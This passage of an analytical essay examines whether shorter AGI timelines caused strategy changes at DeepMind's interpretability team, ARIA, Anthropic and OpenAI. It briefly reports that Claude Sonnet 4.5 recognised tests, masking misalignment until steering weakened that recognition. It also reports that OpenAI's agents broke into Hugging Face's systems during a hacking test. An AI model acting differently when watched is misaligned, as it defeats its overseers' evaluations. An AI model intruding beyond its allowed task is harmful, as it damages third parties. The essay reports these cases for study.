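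Later in 2025, DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the computations inside neural networks, did change direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks practical safety problems, starts with the simplest method that might work, and measures its progress on concrete tasks.

The team's main explanation was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and had predicted that detectors built on these parts would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

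Meanwhile, newer models offered more useful things to study. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0%, because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to weaken this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the adjustment from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

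The team also listed the beliefs its argument depended on. It thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to make work that would pay off in that period valuable. It also thought quick feedback would make research more productive even if AGI were 20 years away, and that either belief alone supported some of its approach. By its own account, then, the team had good reason to change its strategy even without the short forecast, which added urgency.

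Other evidence suggests that doubts about ambitious interpretability did not depend on the forecasts of 2025. Before the announcement, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, one of the founders of the field, had told Wiblin that its most ambitious version was probably dead because the technical and practical barriers were too great. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter said they had doubted the approach for years and had left interpretability out of an earlier list of safety problems.

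The most critical commenter objected to planning for results within ten years, arguing that such limits create a sense of scarcity and steer people away from the open-ended curiosity behind most major discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that reducing AI risk doesn't require a deep theory of intelligence. They disagreed about how science works and how difficult alignment is, and agreeing on when AGI will arrive would not settle that.

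### ARIA's canceled grant

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a program called Safeguarded AI, which develops ways to prove mathematically that AI systems, and the software they write, meet a specification. ARIA had planned to award a single £18 million grant to an organization that would develop machine learning for this purpose. In November 2025 it announced that it would improve the mathematical tools instead.

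David Dalrymple, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, said in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. Dalrymple now expected that, even without ARIA's money, general-purpose models would acquire many of the skills he needed, so he considered a dedicated team much less valuable than before.

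Dalrymple's account of the decision includes details an outsider couldn't have guessed. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't thought of this but quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a call. The surprise about AI progress came before the decision, the account gives a specific mechanism, and ARIA moved the money. The account is still ARIA's own, and weak applications could also have made it easier to cancel the grant, although Dalrymple didn't mention any.

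This argument depends mainly on when AI models would have certain mathematical and programming skills, and little on a date for AGI. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have canceled the same grant. Dalrymple did cite "shorter timelines to societal change from AI" as a reason to apply the tools to software first, perhaps to a provably secure firewall, because feedback comes faster there than in physical systems.

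Six months later, the program had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a second stated reason for changing its strategy. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely, so her program would try to make society more resilient. ARIA moved the £18 million because of the pace of AI progress, but the program's purpose changed because agreement seemed less likely. Only the first reason came up in the November interview, so anyone relying on it would overstate the forecast's role. The change was also smaller than the word "pivot" suggests, since ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the core mission as unchanged.

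### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, required the company to have stricter protections in place before going further if a model reached a certain level of capability. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptably low. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that implication.

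*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how Anthropic changed its default safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict future safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections it already had and promised regular reports on the risks of its models.

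Anthropic gave three official reasons, none of which includes a date for AGI: capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Biology is an example of the first problem. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

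Karnofsky led the work on the new version and gives his personal view of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He saw the revision mainly as a response to design flaws. He had been pushing for it for about a year, and he denied that a sudden realization about regulation had prompted it, because the poor prospects for regulation were already known. Those prospects could still be one of the reasons for the revision, as they are in the official account.

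Later in his explanation, Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross much higher capability thresholds within two years. People understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once models crossed those thresholds. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models almost as severely.

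Under a shorter forecast, such a commitment is more likely to require a long pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adequate security takes six years to build. The commitment requires a four-year pause if models will reach the threshold in two years, and no pause if they will reach it in eight. Anthropic might well have kept the old wording if its leaders had expected models to reach the threshold in 2040, so the forecast was probably a contributing cause even though the official announcement didn't mention it.

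In this case, a short timeline was a reason to give up a commitment to pause, while MIRI used one to argue for a worldwide halt. The two positions are partly compatible, since Karnofsky objects to one company stopping while others continue, and MIRI wants governments to stop them all. But he also doubts that better coordination between developers, which MIRI has made the center of its strategy, is a realistic aim.

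Commercial interest would also explain the revision, since a company that pauses for four years will lose most of its customers. Karnofsky openly weighs risk reduction against "business pain", and argues that burdensome commitments with little benefit cause a backlash against safety. Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real problem, but write that by Anthropic's own logic, it should then push harder for regulation. They also thought Anthropic would probably never have paused under the old policy. If they are right, the revision changed what Anthropic said about pausing more than what it would have done.

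Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI had believed since at least 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and had kept training models throughout that time. It announced the pause about five weeks after the attack, while 80,000 Hours discussed its response to shorter timelines for more than a year.

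The two-week pause is too short to count as a change of strategy, but it shows how differently an incident and a forecast can affect a company. An executive can doubt a forecast, or agree with it and still wait. After a break-in, the company knows who was harmed and when, it has a fault to repair, and customers and officials want to know what it will do.

An incident can also supply the evidence Anthropic lacked in February. Karnofsky had argued that a company pausing alone, without a compelling case that its models were dangerous, would seem to be crying wolf. He added that a pause to raise the alarm might become the best option, depending on the evidence and the politics.

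In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for companies to coordinate on the speed of AI development and for outside evaluators to work inside them. Amodei gave faster progress as a reason, writing that AI was starting to contribute to its own improvement across the industry. The essay also followed a summer of incidents. An attack by AI agents is evidence of what AI can do as well as a security failure, so the same events could have shortened forecasts and made a slowdown easier to propose. The dates alone don't show how much each effect mattered. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which it could do without slowing down.

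### The cases side by side

| Date | Organization or person | Stated timeline | Change | Other stated reasons | Did resources follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | MIRI | AGI before 2035 more likely than it had thought | Faster research, closer ties to AI groups | Already moving that way | Yes, after donations rose |
| Feb. 2023 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI possible within the decade | From grantmaking to AI safety | Planned succession, new opportunities | Yes, his own time |
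| Feb. 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Shorter than five years before (Moskovitz's view) | None | Loss of another large funder | Moskovitz expected more spending on existential risks |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Superintelligence possible this decade | Superalignment team | Goal seemed ambitious but feasible | No, according to insiders |
| 2023 | MIRI | Median of 9 years | Policy ahead of research | Little hope for research, a more receptive public | Yes |
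| March 2025 | 80,000 Hours | AGI by 2030 plausible | Narrowed to AGI | Neglected problem, too few writers | Yes, at least in its podcast |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | Powerful AI by 2030 plausible | None announced | Expects current methods to continue | Not applicable |
| Late 2025 | DeepMind's interpretability team | Some weight on AGI in 2–5 years | Practical problems instead of full reverse-engineering | Disappointing results, more interesting models | Yes, by its own account |
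| Nov. 2025 | ARIA | "Shorter timelines", no date | £18 million moved to tools | International agreement less likely (added in 2026) | Yes |
| Feb. 2026 | Anthropic | Higher thresholds possible within two years (Karnofsky's account) | Dropped its implied commitment to pause | Ambiguous thresholds, politics, competition | Too early to tell |

Everyone in the table who changed strategy gave at least one reason besides the forecast. Organizations with similar forecasts also did different things, most clearly 80,000 Hours and DeepMind in 2025. This comparison is weaker because "plausible" is vague, and the forecasts in the table concern different events, from superintelligence to the crossing of a company's own thresholds. Some of the variation in strategy could come from differences in belief that the wording hides.

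### The organizations that published nothing

The table also omits most organizations that kept their existing strategies, because they rarely write about doing so. It includes DeepMind because DeepMind published a long paper for other purposes, and Open Philanthropy because its main funder answered a question in a comment thread.

Published explanations can overstate how often organizations change strategy when their timelines shorten. Suppose that 100 organizations shorten their forecasts. Twenty change strategy, and 15 of those publish an explanation. Of the 80 that don't change, four publish one. A reader who finds all 19 explanations will see that 79% of the organizations that published one changed strategy, although only 20% of all 100 did.

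Even the 20% would overstate the effect of the forecast, because organizations also change strategy for other reasons. If 15 of 100 similar organizations changed course in the same period without any new forecast, shorter timelines would account for only about five of the 20 changes. Nobody has assembled such a comparison group for AI safety organizations, and the announcements can't serve as one.

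Some changes also go unannounced. A commenter who thanked the DeepMind team for explaining itself wrote, "Most people pivot quietly." An organization that drops a failed project may prefer not to discuss it, while one that can present its decision as a response to rapid progress has a more appealing explanation to give. If so, announcements would overstate how often timelines lead organizations to change strategy.

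### Urgency and direction

One possible explanation for most of these cases is that an organization's timelines determine how urgent its work is and how long it may take, while its comparative advantage, commercial interests and views on the difficulty of alignment determine what work it does.

Organizations with the same timeline can reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how hard alignment is. Karnofsky rejects what he calls a "logistic success curve", on which modest improvements in safety achieve almost nothing and disaster is nearly certain without dramatically better measures. MIRI's view is close to the one he rejects. Suppose an organization can either raise the world's level of safety by one step for certain, or run a campaign with a 5% chance of raising it by ten steps. If every step adds five percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, the certain step is better.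 But if the chance of a good outcome at level *x* is 1/(1 + e^(10−*x*)) and the world is at level 2, the campaign is better, because it adds about 4.4 percentage points on average and the certain step adds about 0.06.

| How safety affects the outcome | Gain from one certain step | Expected gain from the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step adds 5 points | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Logistic curve | 0.06 points | 4.4 points |

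On the logistic curve, the campaign is more than 70 times as valuable as the certain step. Two organizations that agree on when AGI will arrive can therefore disagree about whether small improvements are worth making.

Comparative advantage also fits the evidence well. ARIA stopped funding skills that it expected AI companies to develop anyway. DeepMind's interpretability team chose problems that suited people skilled at working with model internals, and gave the same explanation for the different methods of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which explores freely and for longer before choosing a concrete task. The DeepMind team thought this made sense for researchers with good judgment who are among the first to study each new model, and recommended stricter time limits for most others.

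The effect of commercial interest on strategy is harder to isolate. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had safety strategies that allowed them to keep building more capable AI, while MIRI, which sells no AI, called for a halt. But people who think alignment is manageable are more willing to work at an AI company, so the companies' strategies could follow from that belief, from their need for revenue, or from both. OpenAI's pause went against its short-term commercial interest, although ignoring the attack on Hugging Face could have harmed its business more.

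Urgency and direction are not independent, because a time limit rules out some directions entirely. ARIA is the best evidence of this. Faster progress changed what it funded as well as how quickly it wanted results, because it made one kind of research unnecessary and another more useful. In the simple model of research and campaigning, an organization near the threshold should also switch from one to the other when its forecast shortens. At Anthropic, a two-year forecast helped make a commitment look unworkable, and the company might have kept that commitment under a fifteen-year forecast.

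The proposal also leaves out politics. All three organizations expected rapid progress in AI, but MIRI turned to policy when the public became more receptive, while ARIA and Anthropic lowered their hopes when governments became less receptive. Adding political opportunity would bring the list to five factors, and a theory with five factors can explain almost any ten cases after the fact. The theory would be more convincing if someone wrote down an organization's views on each factor and correctly predicted its next change of strategy.

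### People who choose organizations

An organization's strategy can also influence its forecast, because people choose where to work. The comparison so far has assumed that the forecast comes first. OpenAI advertised its superalignment team with a four-year deadline, which would appeal most to researchers who thought there was little time. 80,000 Hours cited a report on short timelines by someone who was about to join its staff. Karnofsky moved from a foundation with many causes to an AI company while his concern about AI stayed much the same.

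This kind of sorting can shorten an organization's average forecast without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten employees expect AGI in five years and ten expect it in twenty, for an average of 12.5 years. Their organization turns to urgent work for a reason unrelated to timelines, such as a new donor. Five of the employees with twenty-year forecasts leave, and the organization replaces them with people who expect AGI in five years. The average falls to 8.75 years. A staff poll taken afterwards would make it look as if short timelines had caused the change in strategy, even though the change itself lowered the average.

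Forecasts from the same people before and after a change would show this, but organizations rarely publish them, and MIRI's 2023 poll had no earlier counterpart. The problem applies less to ARIA, because its decision began with a change in the expectations of one person, the program's director. It hardly applies to Karnofsky, who is one person and stated his forecast before he moved. Sorting may still explain why he joined Anthropic, whose leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing dangerous thresholds within two years. But he is also married to the company's president, as he disclosed in 2023, so a shared view of timelines is only one possible reason for his choice.
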